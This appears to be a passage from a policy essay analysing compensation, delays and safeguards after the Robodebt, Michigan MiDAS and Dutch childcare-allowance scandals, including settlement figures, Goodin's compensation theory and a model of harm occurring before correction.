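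Credit records are harder to repair. A credit agency can delete a judgment that a court has overturned, but the record of a bankruptcy is still accurate even if the debt behind it was false. US law allows credit agencies to report a bankruptcy for up to ten years, which in DeRocco's case would mean until 2025. Correcting a record also doesn't reverse a bank's earlier refusal of a mortgage.

Compensation can pay for a similar house, though often at a much higher cost than the original debt. If a Dutch family sold a house for €200,000 to meet a €22,000 demand, and the price of similar houses later rose by half, they would need €100,000 more than the sale price to buy one. Compensation could cover the difference, but it usually could not return the same house or let the children grow up near the friends they had there.

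Someone who loses a career or marriage may have to start again many years older, and neither loss has a market price. FOX 2 reports that 350 people in Michigan pleaded guilty to fraud they had not committed, and that some of those accused could not pass background checks for jobs. Overturning a conviction doesn't give someone the experience and promotions they would have had by then. Couples can reconcile, and some who separated under the strain of a debt would have separated anyway.

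Placing a child in care is harder to undo than bankruptcy or the loss of a home, and suicide cannot be undone at all. A child who comes home after five years may rebuild a relationship with their parents, but the family cannot get back the years they spent apart.

A loss can also become less reversible over time. A missed mortgage payment is fully reversible as long as the lender will accept it late. Even after a foreclosure sale in Michigan, the former owner usually has six months to buy the house back. After that, the family no longer has any right to the home, even if the agency refunds every dollar it took.

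## How much can money, apology and reunion repair?

All three governments eventually paid people compensation beyond the money they had taken. Some of it covered losses that money can make good, such as interest on a loan. The rest went to people who had lost a home, a marriage or years with a child, and could not restore what they had lost.

In *Theories of compensation* (1989), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them a different satisfaction that leaves them as well off overall. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person.

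If the government paid the interest on Maria's loan and a college gave her a new place on the nursing course, she could carry on with the life she had planned. That would be means-replacing compensation. A cheque for A$5,000 for the year she spent on her sister's sofa would be ends-displacing compensation, because she can't buy the year back with it. Goodin thinks the second kind is a poorer remedy but worth paying when nothing better is possible.

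### Australia: two settlements

The first class action settlement, in 2021, did little more than compensate people for the time the government had held their money. The A$112 million it provided was about 15 per cent of the A$751 million the government had recovered, or roughly three years' interest at 5 per cent. Shared among 394,000 people, it came to about A$280 each before legal costs, which might have covered the interest on a small loan but not the losses from an eviction.

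The Royal Commission then uncovered information that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, and lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further A$548.5 million. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), A$475 million of this is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. That is nearly twice the average amount the government had taken from people who paid.

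The number of people who registered is less than 30% of the 433,000 who had averaged debts. Some of the others may have thought their loss was too small to bother with, and some probably never heard about the claim or did not want to deal with the government again.

SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to be the sum of the A$1.763 billion in averaged debts and the two settlements. If so, nearly three-quarters of the total is money that people never owed, and only about A$660 million is compensation and the expense of paying it. The Robodebt settlement was Australia's largest until November 2026, when a judge approved A$750 million in a class action over Toyota vehicles, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Record Toyota settlement comes with fresh warning over class action deeds*.

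Taxes and benefit rules can also reduce what a claimant gains from compensation. Under the simplified income test used for Maria earlier, a payment of A$3,800 counted as income in one fortnight would have reduced her A$600 benefit for that fortnight to zero. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a government plan to exempt the payments from tax, income tests and the recovery of other debts to the state. Parliament passed the necessary bill on 17 September 2026, a week after its introduction, according to OPAX's tracking page, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

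The litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, financed the case in return for a commission. Caulfield (2026) reports that the company is challenging a decision that halved this commission from A$71 million. If the commission comes out of the compensation, as is usual in such cases, the disputed half is worth about A$280 to each claimant, as much as the average person's share of the first settlement.

Bereaved relatives can claim for a psychiatric illness to which the death contributed, and the estate can claim funeral expenses, but neither claim compensates for the death itself. Money for an illness can pay for treatment and replace lost wages, so it is partly means-replacing.

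In September 2026, AAP reported that the government expected victims to receive payments before the end of the year. Individually assessed claims may take until July 2028. Someone who received a debt notice in 2016 may therefore wait ten to twelve years for full payment.

### Michigan: a deadline that excluded the earliest victims

In Michigan, people first had to establish in court that they could seek damages. Grant Bauserman and others sued the unemployment agency in 2015, alleging that it had seized their property without due process. The state's supreme court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution, and a few months later, in 2022, the state announced a US$20 million settlement.

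An earlier ruling by the same court, in 2019, had already excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused. It limited the class to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began. The people who had suffered longest were therefore the most likely to get nothing. Someone whose tax refund the agency took in February 2015 was outside the class, even if the agency then took a quarter of their pay for the next two years.

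Judge Douglas Shapiro gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the lawyers identified 8,205 eligible class members, and 3,206 of them filed claims. So only about 8 per cent of the roughly 40,000 people first thought to be affected received anything from the settlement.

Interest had increased the fund to nearly US$21 million, of which an estimated US$6.6 million went to lawyers' fees. After administrative expenses, US$13.2 million remained for claimants, an average of about US$4,100 each. Every claimant received a share of the two-thirds set aside for economic losses. The rest went to 969 people who had suffered hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction, at an average of US$4,131 each.

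Jennifer Lord, the claimants' lawyer, said every eligible class member would receive more than 100 per cent of what the agency had seized from them. Shapiro congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better". This is a good result for the economic losses, and some claimants had presumably already recovered the seized money. But US$4,131 would not restore a home or a credit record, and the percentage of seized money repaid does not measure the harm of an eviction.

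One woman, Nakeya Brown, drove from Florida to object to the settlement. She said the seizures from her had begun in April 2015, which was late enough to qualify for the class. But an administrative judge had found that she left her job voluntarily and so was not entitled to benefits. She disputed that finding, and Shapiro told her he had no authority to change it. The settlement could compensate people only for the kinds of wrong decision it covered.

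The lawyers expected the awards to go out before April 2024. By then, someone whose money the agency first took in March 2015 would have waited about nine years.

### The Netherlands: €30,000 first, proof later

The Dutch government was far more generous to most of the people it recognised as victims, but much slower with those who had lost the most. *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"; Van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025) explains how this happened. It is the report of an emergency committee that the government asked to find out why its compensation programme had stalled.

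In March 2020, an earlier advisory committee recommended compensating parents who had been wrongly made to repay at least €10,000, and expected no more than about 1,800 of them. The cabinet lowered the threshold to €1,500 and expected 20,000. That December, it promised €30,000 to every parent who passed a light check. By the time applications closed at the end of 2023, almost 70,000 parents had applied. A year later, the government had recognised 40,342 as victims, and the committee expected a final total of about 44,000.

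After the light check, a caseworker makes a full assessment, using much the same formula as for the CAF 11 parents. Compensation consists of the lost allowance, a further 25 per cent of that sum, €500 for each half-year of waiting, interest and certain costs. A parent who wrongly lost €9,000 and waited eight years would be due €9,000, €2,250 and €8,000, or €19,250 before interest and costs. But the parent has already received €30,000 and keeps all of it. About 60 per cent of recognised parents were in this position. The others receive the amount by which their total exceeds €30,000.

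By August 2024 the state had also paid €184.2 million towards debts that about 24,700 parents owed to private companies, an average of nearly €7,500 per parent. Municipalities offered help with housing, work, healthcare, family life and money. In Goodin's terms, this help may be the best part of the programme, because a flat or a training course replaces a lost one more closely than cash does. But municipalities could not always provide it, because the country was short of housing and mental healthcare had long waiting lists.

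Parents with larger losses, such as a career, the value of a house or their health, must claim separately for actual damage once the full assessment is complete. By the end of 2024 there were five ways to do this. One official committee calculated each loss and asked for evidence. It had received 5,486 claims, and 736 parents had a decision. The foundation (Gelijk)waardig Herstel sent a writer to listen to the parent's story, then applied fixed amounts and asked for proof of only some losses, such as income. It had reached 472 agreements from 2,626 applications. Across all five routes, about 1,300 parents had received an outcome.

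Van Dam and colleagues estimated that up to 26,000 parents might eventually claim actual damage. The three main routes together completed about 130 cases a month, so the programme would need another 15 to 20 years at that rate. A parent who lost the allowance in 2013 could wait until the 2040s. The committee proposed replacing the five routes with two and using one scale of damages, which should shorten the wait considerably if it works.

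The children of recognised parents receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, under a separate scheme. This scheme moved much faster, and by the end of 2024 it had paid about 101,000 of the 113,500 children in its records. A child who spent ten years in foster care receives the same amount as a child of the same age who stayed at home. If a child has died, the scheme for surviving relatives pays the same amount.

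The table compares the main payments. Times run from the wrongful demand, or in Michigan from the first seizure.

| Payment | People | Average | Time to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 settlement | 394,000 | A$280 before legal costs | 2–6 years to court approval |
| Australia, 2026 settlement | 125,000 | A$3,800 before any commission | 7–13 years |
| Michigan, *Bauserman* | 3,206 | US$4,100 | Up to 9 years |
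| Netherlands, standard payment | About 44,000 expected | At least €30,000 | At least 3 years for most, often much longer |
| Netherlands, actual damage | About 1,300 by the end of 2024 | Unknown | Up to about 30 years at the 2024 pace |

### Did the Dutch pay the wrong people?

In June 2026, the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents who received compensation had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the investigation, which relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, these payments would total at least €600 million.

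The dispute is about whether the tax administration sent parents a letter before stopping their allowance. The compensation programme treated a parent as a victim if the tax administration had sent no letter, because the parent then had no chance to show that the claim was honest. Many parents said they had received no letter. The tax administration had records of the letters it had sent, but ministers would not let the caseworkers use them. In 2026 the government's auditors concluded that these records were accurate.

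The ministry did not explicitly deny the story. It replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because many people had assumed the records were incomplete. That choice was defensible in 2020, when the government had just spent years disbelieving honest parents. It is harder to defend the ministry's refusal to check the records after officials had repeatedly warned that the records were reliable.

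A letter doesn't prove that the decision to stop the allowance was right, so some of the 20,000 may have suffered an unjust clawback of another kind. If most had not, the scheme spent money and caseworkers' time on them while parents with ruinous losses waited in the same queue. Counting them as victims may also have diluted the CBS comparison of child protection measures, because no clawback had harmed them.

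### When the remedy does harm

The Dutch programme repeated part of the original injustice. Years after the all-or-nothing clawbacks, parents with the largest losses again had to document events a decade old, and some had probably lost their papers when they lost their homes. Van Dam and colleagues describe a government that keeps asking parents for receipts and seems not to trust them.

Parents also had to keep repeating their story. They told it to a caseworker, who used only part of it, and then had to tell it again to the next office. The committee found only two places where the method of listening really worked, and one of them handled few cases. In surveys it cites from 2021 and 2024, most parents wanted to close the matter and get on with their lives. They were unhappy with how long the process took, how confusing it was and how officials spoke to them.

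Some delays caused others. Parents wanted to see their own files, which staff had to assemble from more than 20 computer systems. When the files did not arrive, parents increasingly lodged formal objections just to get them, which held up the objections about money. Parents could also demand a penalty payment when the government missed a deadline, and the government budgeted €115 million for these penalties over 2024 and 2025. Handling the demands left staff less time for the claims. The committee recommended abolishing the penalties because they made the delays worse.

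It also argued that a compensation programme can't be fast, careful and tailored to each person at once. The standard €30,000 payment was fairly fast and required little proof, but it gave many people more than they had lost and perhaps went to many who had lost nothing. Calculating each loss exactly avoids this, but some parents will grow old before it is finished. In Michigan, compensation missed people for another reason, because about 5,000 eligible class members never filed a claim.

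Australia's refund of principal avoided most of these problems because the department already knew whom it had charged and how. Nobody has similar records of lost careers or broken marriages, so a government has to either ask people for some evidence of these losses or pay everyone the same amount. Fixed sums with a light check seem better for most people, even if some payments are wrong, because having to wait and prove a claim adds to the harm people have already suffered. The exceptions are parents whose losses are so large that a fixed sum would be unfair to them.

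### Bringing children home

After the Hamer committee reported on children taken from affected families, the Dutch government (2025) acknowledged that the state had caused these children additional harm. It promised to explore support for their education and to publicise a support team that helps parents and children recover, whether the placement was compulsory or formally voluntary. Young people could also read their files, discuss them with the child protection agencies and add their own account.

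A support team can arrange contact and help a family deal with agencies, but it can't decide that a child must go home. The Deceuninck family's experience suggests how difficult reunion can be. Nora was three months old when she and her sister Zoë went to live with a foster family. The tax administration had wrongly caused their parents serious financial trouble, and the parents understood the placement to be temporary. They regained parental authority only after the scandal became public and after many legal proceedings.

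Even then, the girls did not go home immediately, because they had built a life with the foster family. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that Zoë returned after 10 years and 9 months and Nora, by then 12, after 11 years and 9 months. Their father called it time "you can never recover". The family has since left the Netherlands to start again.

This reunion is about as successful as one can be after so long, but much of the harm remains. The parents have their daughters back but missed almost all of the girls' childhood. To go home, Nora also had to leave the only household she could remember living in. Some children in her position would reasonably prefer to stay, and a government that forced them to return would harm them again.

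### An apology in January

On 25 September 2026, three members of the government wrote to parliament that the cabinet wanted to apologise to the children in January 2027. According to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), the government had announced the plan more than a year earlier, then worked with the National Youth Council to find out what young people wanted the apology to say and what form it should take. The apology would come more than five years after the placements became a public issue, and up to twelve years after the earliest placements in the CBS count.

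Consulting the children may have been worth part of that delay. The philosopher Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only covers a loss. On the view she describes as dominant, money can't fully repair a moral wrong unless an apology or punishment comes with it. The Deceuninck girls had asked their parents whether they themselves were to blame. A child who believed that for years, or who believed their parents were criminals, has a particular reason to want the state to say otherwise.

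The Robodebt settlement is closer to compensation without apology. Ministers had apologised separately, but the government paid without admitting liability. Governments have a reason to separate payment from apology, because an admission can cost them more in court. This leaves recipients unsure whether the government is sorry or just decided that settling was cheaper.

### The dispute over the files

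Many of the children also want to know whether their own placement was justified. Parents had hoped the Hamer committee would reopen individual files, but it reached only a general judgement. In early September 2026, EenVandaag reported that the government would not re-examine the files for now. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied that she had made no final decision.

Two weeks later, Nieuws.nl reported that the government would start re-examining files at the request of parents and young people. That report was either too optimistic or described something much smaller, because by 2 December Van Bruggen was only considering a trial in 2027 with a limited number of files, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026). Some 300 children had meanwhile sent parliament a letter asking for a review. One of them,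 16-year-old Aleyna Kirci, said that being taken from home is no small thing, "so there must have been a good reason for it".

Researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to do the reviews since 2022. Van Bruggen says she can't simply hire them, because a contract of this size requires an open tender, and that she must first settle the legal framework and protect people's privacy. The annexes to her September letter, listed on the parliament's page *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, include a document about a temporary law on exchanging personal data. These obstacles are real, but the government has known about the placements since 2021 and could have started on such a law much earlier.

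Elianne Zijlstra, a Groningen professor of children's rights, objects to the trial because it would include some children and leave out others, who already distrust the state. Her objection is understandable but not decisive, because a trial could show whether reviews help before thousands of people go through one. This argument depends on the government committing to extend the trial if the reviews help, which it has not yet done.

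A review might also disappoint the people who ask for it. The Dutch courts studied their own files and concluded that they could not tell from them how a family's problems had arisen or in what order. A broader investigation can sometimes establish more, as when the justice inspectorate found that the clawback had played a role in 17 of the 20 families it examined. Reviewers would probably have to interview the family as well as read the papers, and tell some children that nobody can now determine how their family's problems arose.

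A review could lead to renewed contact or a return home for children still in placement. Van Bruggen says current cases will have priority, which makes sense because these children have the most to lose from further delay. A review can offer only an explanation to people who were placed as children and are now adults, but Zijlstra thinks this would help them leave the placement behind and rebuild family relationships. Reviewing their cases would cost the government little compared with what it has already paid.

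### Does full compensation make a harm reversible?

An economist might say that money fully repairs a harm if it leaves someone as well off, by their own judgement, as they would have been without the wrong decision. This argument is persuasive for many of the harms these systems caused. Someone who lost A$2,000 to Robodebt, spent a few unpleasant weeks on the phone and later received a refund and A$3,800 might say that they came out ahead. It would be strange to call that harm irreversible just because nobody can give back the weeks.

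A government can rely on this view only if it pays. Harm that money could have repaired remains if the money doesn't arrive, or arrives after the person has died. Fewer than one in ten of the people MiDAS was first thought to have harmed received anything from the settlement, and the Dutch parents still waiting are those with the largest losses.

Goodin accepts that people sell irreplaceable things every day, but he objects to forcing the trade on them. Suppose someone sells your house without asking you, gets an excellent price and points out that you would have accepted it. You could still complain that you never agreed, and that you now have to build a different life from the one you chose. Goodin also cites a survey for a commission on a third London airport, in which eight per cent of residents said no price would make up for having to move. They probably meant that several million pounds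 would make them richer but would not replace their friends and neighbours.

For that reason, Goodin thinks people should prepare differently for replaceable and irreplaceable losses. He mentions a church that owned a Constable painting worth £100,000 and insured it for only £2,000. The vicar said there was no point in insuring it for its full value because they could never replace it. It would have been reasonable to spend much more than that on a better lock.

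*The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about small island states whose people may lose their homeland, argues that neither of Goodin's kinds of compensation works for such a loss, and that offering a substitute can sometimes add to the harm. A bereaved mother might feel the same about a cheque for her son's death. Others will want the money because they need it or because it makes the state admit that something serious happened. A government should offer it and let people decide whether to accept it, without describing the loss as settled.

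The main difficulty for Goodin's argument is that governments can't avoid every risk of an irreplaceable loss. Any system that collects debts from hundreds of thousands of people on low incomes will occasionally reach someone in despair, even if every debt is correct. Goodin does not deny this. A policy may be worth having despite such losses, but its benefits must justify it, not the promise of compensation. He distinguishes paying a soldier's widow £100,000 after the soldier's death from using that sum to decide whether to buy flak jackets. Similarly, Australia was right to provide for bereaved families in the settlement, but an official planning a debt system could not justifiably subtract those payments from the harm of a suicide and conclude that little was at stake.

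## Why did harm become permanent before the correction came?

A person who receives a wrong demand for money may suffer an irreversible loss, such as a death or years apart from a child, before the government cancels the demand. Suppose a wrong decision adds the same risk of such a loss, h, each month the person waits, and the government corrects decisions at a steady monthly rate, c. Losses and corrections then occur in the ratio of h to c, so the share of people who suffer the loss before the correction is h/(h + c).

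On these assumptions, the average correction delay is 1/c months. If that delay is 24 months, c is about 0.042. With a 1 per cent monthly risk, the share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.042), or about 19 per cent. If the average delay is only two months, c is 0.5 and the share falls to about 2 per cent. Halving either the 1 per cent risk or the 24-month delay would reduce the share from 19 to about 11 per cent.

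These inputs are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured the monthly risk for any of the three systems. One per cent is certainly too high for suicides or children taken into care, but it might not be too high for a wider group of losses that also counts homes, careers and marriages.

Constant rates are also a simplification. The risk may be highest within hours of the first notice, as it seems to have been for Jarrad Madgwick, or much later, when a family has used up its savings. Governments may cancel decisions in one batch, as Australia did. If everyone waited exactly 24 months, the share would be 21 per cent instead of 19.

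The order of correction can matter more. Suppose half the people face a monthly risk of 1.8 per cent and the other half 0.2 per cent, so the average is still 1 per cent. If high-risk people wait 36 months on average and low-risk people wait 12, about 21 per cent of the whole group suffer the loss. If the government corrects the high-risk cases first and the two average waits are swapped, the share is 12 per cent. The worse order is also more likely, because people in serious trouble are less likely to have kept their payslips, opened their post or found a lawyer.

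### From the first warning to the halt

In Australia and the Netherlands, officials had heard serious objections years before either government stopped.

| Country | Warning about the rules | Warning about harm to claimants | Halt | First warning to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2014, government lawyers | Early 2016, a compliance officer | November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Netherlands | 2004, Council of State | Late 2012, tax officials | October–November 2019 | About 15 years |
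| Michigan | Unknown | By April 2015, a backlog of appeals | August 2015 | At least 4 months |

The Dutch interval is long because it starts with general advice to include a hardship clause in the law. It is seven years if counted from the officials' warning in 2012. Michigan's interval is short partly because it ends when the agency stopped making new automatic findings. The agency did not finish reviewing the old ones until August 2017, so someone it accused in October 2013 could have waited 46 months to have the finding cancelled.

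### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

In 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation their department was responsible for. That year the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand. More than 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some differences may have been small, but the result was a good reason to test the method further. Instead, officials removed references to averaging from the proposal and told a cabinet committee there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

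Staff noticed the problem soon after the launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. A year later she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with her concerns. When another Centrelink worker went to a journalist in January 2017, Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, dictated comments for the journalist within 15 minutes. None of the comments dealt with the incorrect debts, according to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia.

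The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it did. By early 2017 the press was full of complaints, and several bodies that could have forced a correction had begun to look at the scheme.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation should have shortened the delay but probably lengthened it. On 6 January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked his staff for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that Campbell had this work stopped because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a new opinion that contradicted it and a false assurance that Human Services had changed the process. The Ombudsman's report that April gave substantial weight to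 the assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments kept citing the report in their defence.

Tribunals could correct individual debts but not the scheme. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly pay records. The department did not appeal because its lawyers saw no ground for it. An appeal could have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other claimants could not cite his. The department also did not mention the ruling to other tribunal members.

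The department later argued that it could reject Carney's reasoning because some tribunal members had ruled differently. Tribunal members often disagree, and a department can't change a national programme after every defeat. But if it believed Carney was wrong, it could have asked a higher body to settle the question. Instead, it accepted defeat in the case he decided and continued to use averaging in others.

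Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Commission concluded that the government's strategy in her case was to avoid a ruling on averaging. People who could sue got their debts corrected quickly, but each case the government conceded early removed a chance to correct everyone else's.

Officials were slow to act on legal advice even when it was clear. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion on averaging, which the department paid for but never had finalised. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects and recommended a senior opinion. Officials took five months to request one from the Solicitor-General, the government's leading courtroom lawyer. He gave it on 24 September, the minister learned of it on 29 October,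 and the department stopped averaging on 19 November. The eight weeks after he gave his opinion were a small part of the delay, but legal doubt could no longer explain them.

### Dutch officials and judges relied on each other

In 2009 the Dutch tax administration asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could cut the childcare allowance to zero when a parent had not paid their own contribution. He thought a proportionate award was possible and that each case should be assessed individually. He considered the all-or-nothing approach only "arguable". According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the tax administration chose that approach because it believed these parents were committing fraud, then asked the courts to uphold it.

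In late 2012 officials advised Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, against reclaiming every year's allowance from parents at a childcare organisation called De Appelbloesem. Weekers wanted to be more lenient and ask only for the unpaid contributions. On 19 December the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld reclaiming the full allowance in such cases. His officials then told him he had no other legal option, and he accepted their advice.

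The judges had deferred to the tax administration's interpretation of the law, and the tax administration then cited the judges as the reason it could not change that interpretation. Parliament could have changed the law at any time, but responsibility for the allowance was split between the finance ministry, which administered it, and the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the rules. When tax officials proposed in 2014 to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, Weekers's successor agreed, but officials at social affairs did not want the change, and he gave the matter no further thought.

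Outside bodies had also warned the government. In an April 2024 parliamentary debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the MP Stultiens listed some of the advice it had ignored. In 2014, for example, the National Ombudsman had asked the government to give people the benefit of the doubt and not to demand impossible proof. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on the CAF 11 fraud case called for compensation, as a senior benefits official had that March. The government apologised to some parents and told them to claim damages individually.

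Ministers had a partial excuse, because officials mostly presented the problem to them as a few cases of fraud and rarely explained how severe its consequences were. That excuse was weaker by the summer of 2019, when Menno Snel, the state secretary, knew that other parents had suffered similar treatment and that compulsory recovery was continuing, but let it go on until November.

### Michigan claimants who never saw the accusation

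In Michigan, many people could not contest the decision because they did not know about it. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a union article, says that the computer sent messages to obscure online accounts, often six months or more after the event. The union represented workers' interests, but the state's auditor general similarly found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Someone who first heard of the accusation when the agency took their tax refund could not have contested it before then.

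Those who did appeal had to wait. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were awaiting a judge in April 2015. Judges upheld the agency's fraud findings in only 8 per cent of appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not prove that 92 per cent of all findings were wrong. But losing nearly every contested case should have alarmed the agency.

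The auditor general's two reports on MiDAS came out in February and April 2016, too late to speed up the halt. The first state review found a 93 per cent error rate, but the agency still had about 30,000 other fraud findings from the same period to check. In December 2016 Michigan Public (2016) quoted US congressman Sander Levin as saying that the state should re-examine them all without being pushed. The agency then agreed to re-examine them.

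### What made the losses come sooner

The delays would have done less damage if people could have kept their money while they waited. In Michigan the agency often took a quarter of someone's pay or a whole tax refund before any judge had considered the accusation. Each deduction left less for rent or a car repair. If collection doubled the monthly risk in the earlier example from 1 to 2 per cent, and delays averaged 24 months, the share of people who suffered the loss before the correction would rise from 19 to 32 per cent.

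Australia increased the pressure on debtors while the legality of the debts was in doubt. Human Services paid debt collectors a commission and required them to warn people about severe measures. A law passed in 2016 removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, Tudge's successor, approved these travel bans for Robodebt, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." The department also extended interest charges to more debts that year.

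The burden of proof delayed correction and sped up harm. Finding five-year-old payslips took time, and anyone who could not find them faced collection sooner. Human Services had tested its procedure on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, and about 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them. Some may have moved house, and others may have been too ill or frightened to reply. The department nevertheless relied on averaging when people did not respond. In the Netherlands, Stultiens told parliament that the tax administration demanded excessive proof from parents while losing documents they had already sent.

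Penalties made the debts larger. In Michigan, someone who might have paid the original debt from savings could lose their home with the penalties added.

Parents labelled as fraudsters then found it harder to get help. In the Netherlands, a parent with an ordinary benefit debt could ask for instalments they could afford and, after two years, stop paying even if some of the debt remained. A parent whom the tax administration suspected of malice or gross negligence generally had no such limit. Debt counsellors could refuse to help, and other organisations treated the parent as a fraudster too. According to two official memoranda from late 2019, officials had rejected around two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans because they suspected malice or gross negligence, often without a second person checking the decision.

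An official memo from February 2016 proposed going further by automatically applying the label to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. It is unclear whether anyone carried this out. If they did, the parents with the largest debts would have lost the right to affordable instalments.

### What did automation add?

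Automation most clearly increased the volume of cases. MiDAS on its own made about 40,000 accusations of fraud in 23 months, or some 1,700 a month. Australia aimed to start as many debt interventions in a week as the department had usually made in a year, according to Information Age. At the old manual rate of about 20,000 reviews a year, reviewing the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan would have taken 43 years.

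Speed matters because warnings take time to arrive. If a faulty method produces one wrong debt a day and officials need a year to notice and stop it, they have about 365 debts to correct. At 1,000 a day, they have 365,000, and the appeals alone may overwhelm the tribunals and lengthen the delay for everyone.

Software also repeats a mistake exactly. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press show that MiDAS had a fault in importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed (story reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). A careful clerk might have noticed the gap in a file and phoned the employer. The Centrelink worker who spoke to the press described a similar fault in Robodebt, which could count the same income twice when it failed to identify an employer correctly.

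Both agencies also left fewer experienced staff able to intervene. According to a later article in Michigan Building Trades' *Hello state UIA is lousy at detecting fraud and answering calls*, the state bought the US$47 million MiDAS system partly to replace jobs. In Australia, the online process worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many short-term and agency workers to answer enquiries. Staff noticed wrong debts, as Taylor's warnings show, but managers gave them little power to correct the method.

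If Human Services had kept to 20,000 manual reviews a year and its clerks had used averaging in every one, they would have produced fewer than 90,000 wrong debts between July 2015 and November 2019. Robodebt produced averaged debts for about 433,000 people. This comparison is rough, since the government could have hired more clerks. But the expense would probably have discouraged it, whereas automation made a plan of this size look affordable.

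Michigan allows a more direct comparison between decisions made with and without staff. In 2018 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported the agency's figures for the 62,784 fraud cases it had re-examined. The software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The combined error rate is about 70 per cent, which matches the agency's later press release. At that rate, the agency cancelled about 44,000 accusations, not the 53,000 implied by applying the 85 per cent rate to every case.

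Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency may have given staff the cases with better evidence. But staff still got 44 per cent of their cases wrong, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. They worked under the same rules and perhaps started from cases the software had flagged.

The Dutch clawbacks are stronger evidence that officials can cause permanent harm without much automation. Australia's income apportionment error shows that staff working manually can also repeat a mistake for decades if they all learn the same wrong rule.

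Automation can help with correction once a government decides to act. Australia could refund the averaged debts in bulk because the software had left records of how it calculated them. Automation made the errors faster to produce and, in Australia, faster to reverse, but it did not speed up officials' decision to act, which took years.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

Suspending collection while someone challenges a debt lowers the monthly risk of permanent harm, even before the agency knows who is right. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended it, and Michigan promised it in 2017 for appeals against fraud findings. The main drawback is that some people who owe money pay later, and some never pay. This is usually a small harm compared with collecting a false debt, which can cause a family to lose a home that the agency can't give back, whereas valid debts can still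 be collected after the challenge.

Pausing collection during an appeal protects only people who appeal, and many in Michigan did not know they had anything to appeal against. No study seems to have measured how many losses such a pause prevents. A better rule would forbid collection until the agency had confirmed that the person received the notice. But only a safeguard that worked before the notice was sent could have helped people like Jarrad Madgwick, who died before any collection began.

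Human review can do that, and Michigan's figures suggest that it helps, though not nearly enough. The agency said in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* that the staff who took over these decisions from the software also contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Such review is more promising than asking someone to approve the software's result. If each case took two hours, reviewing 1,700 a month would have needed about 23 full-time staff, a small expense compared with a US$47 million computer system.

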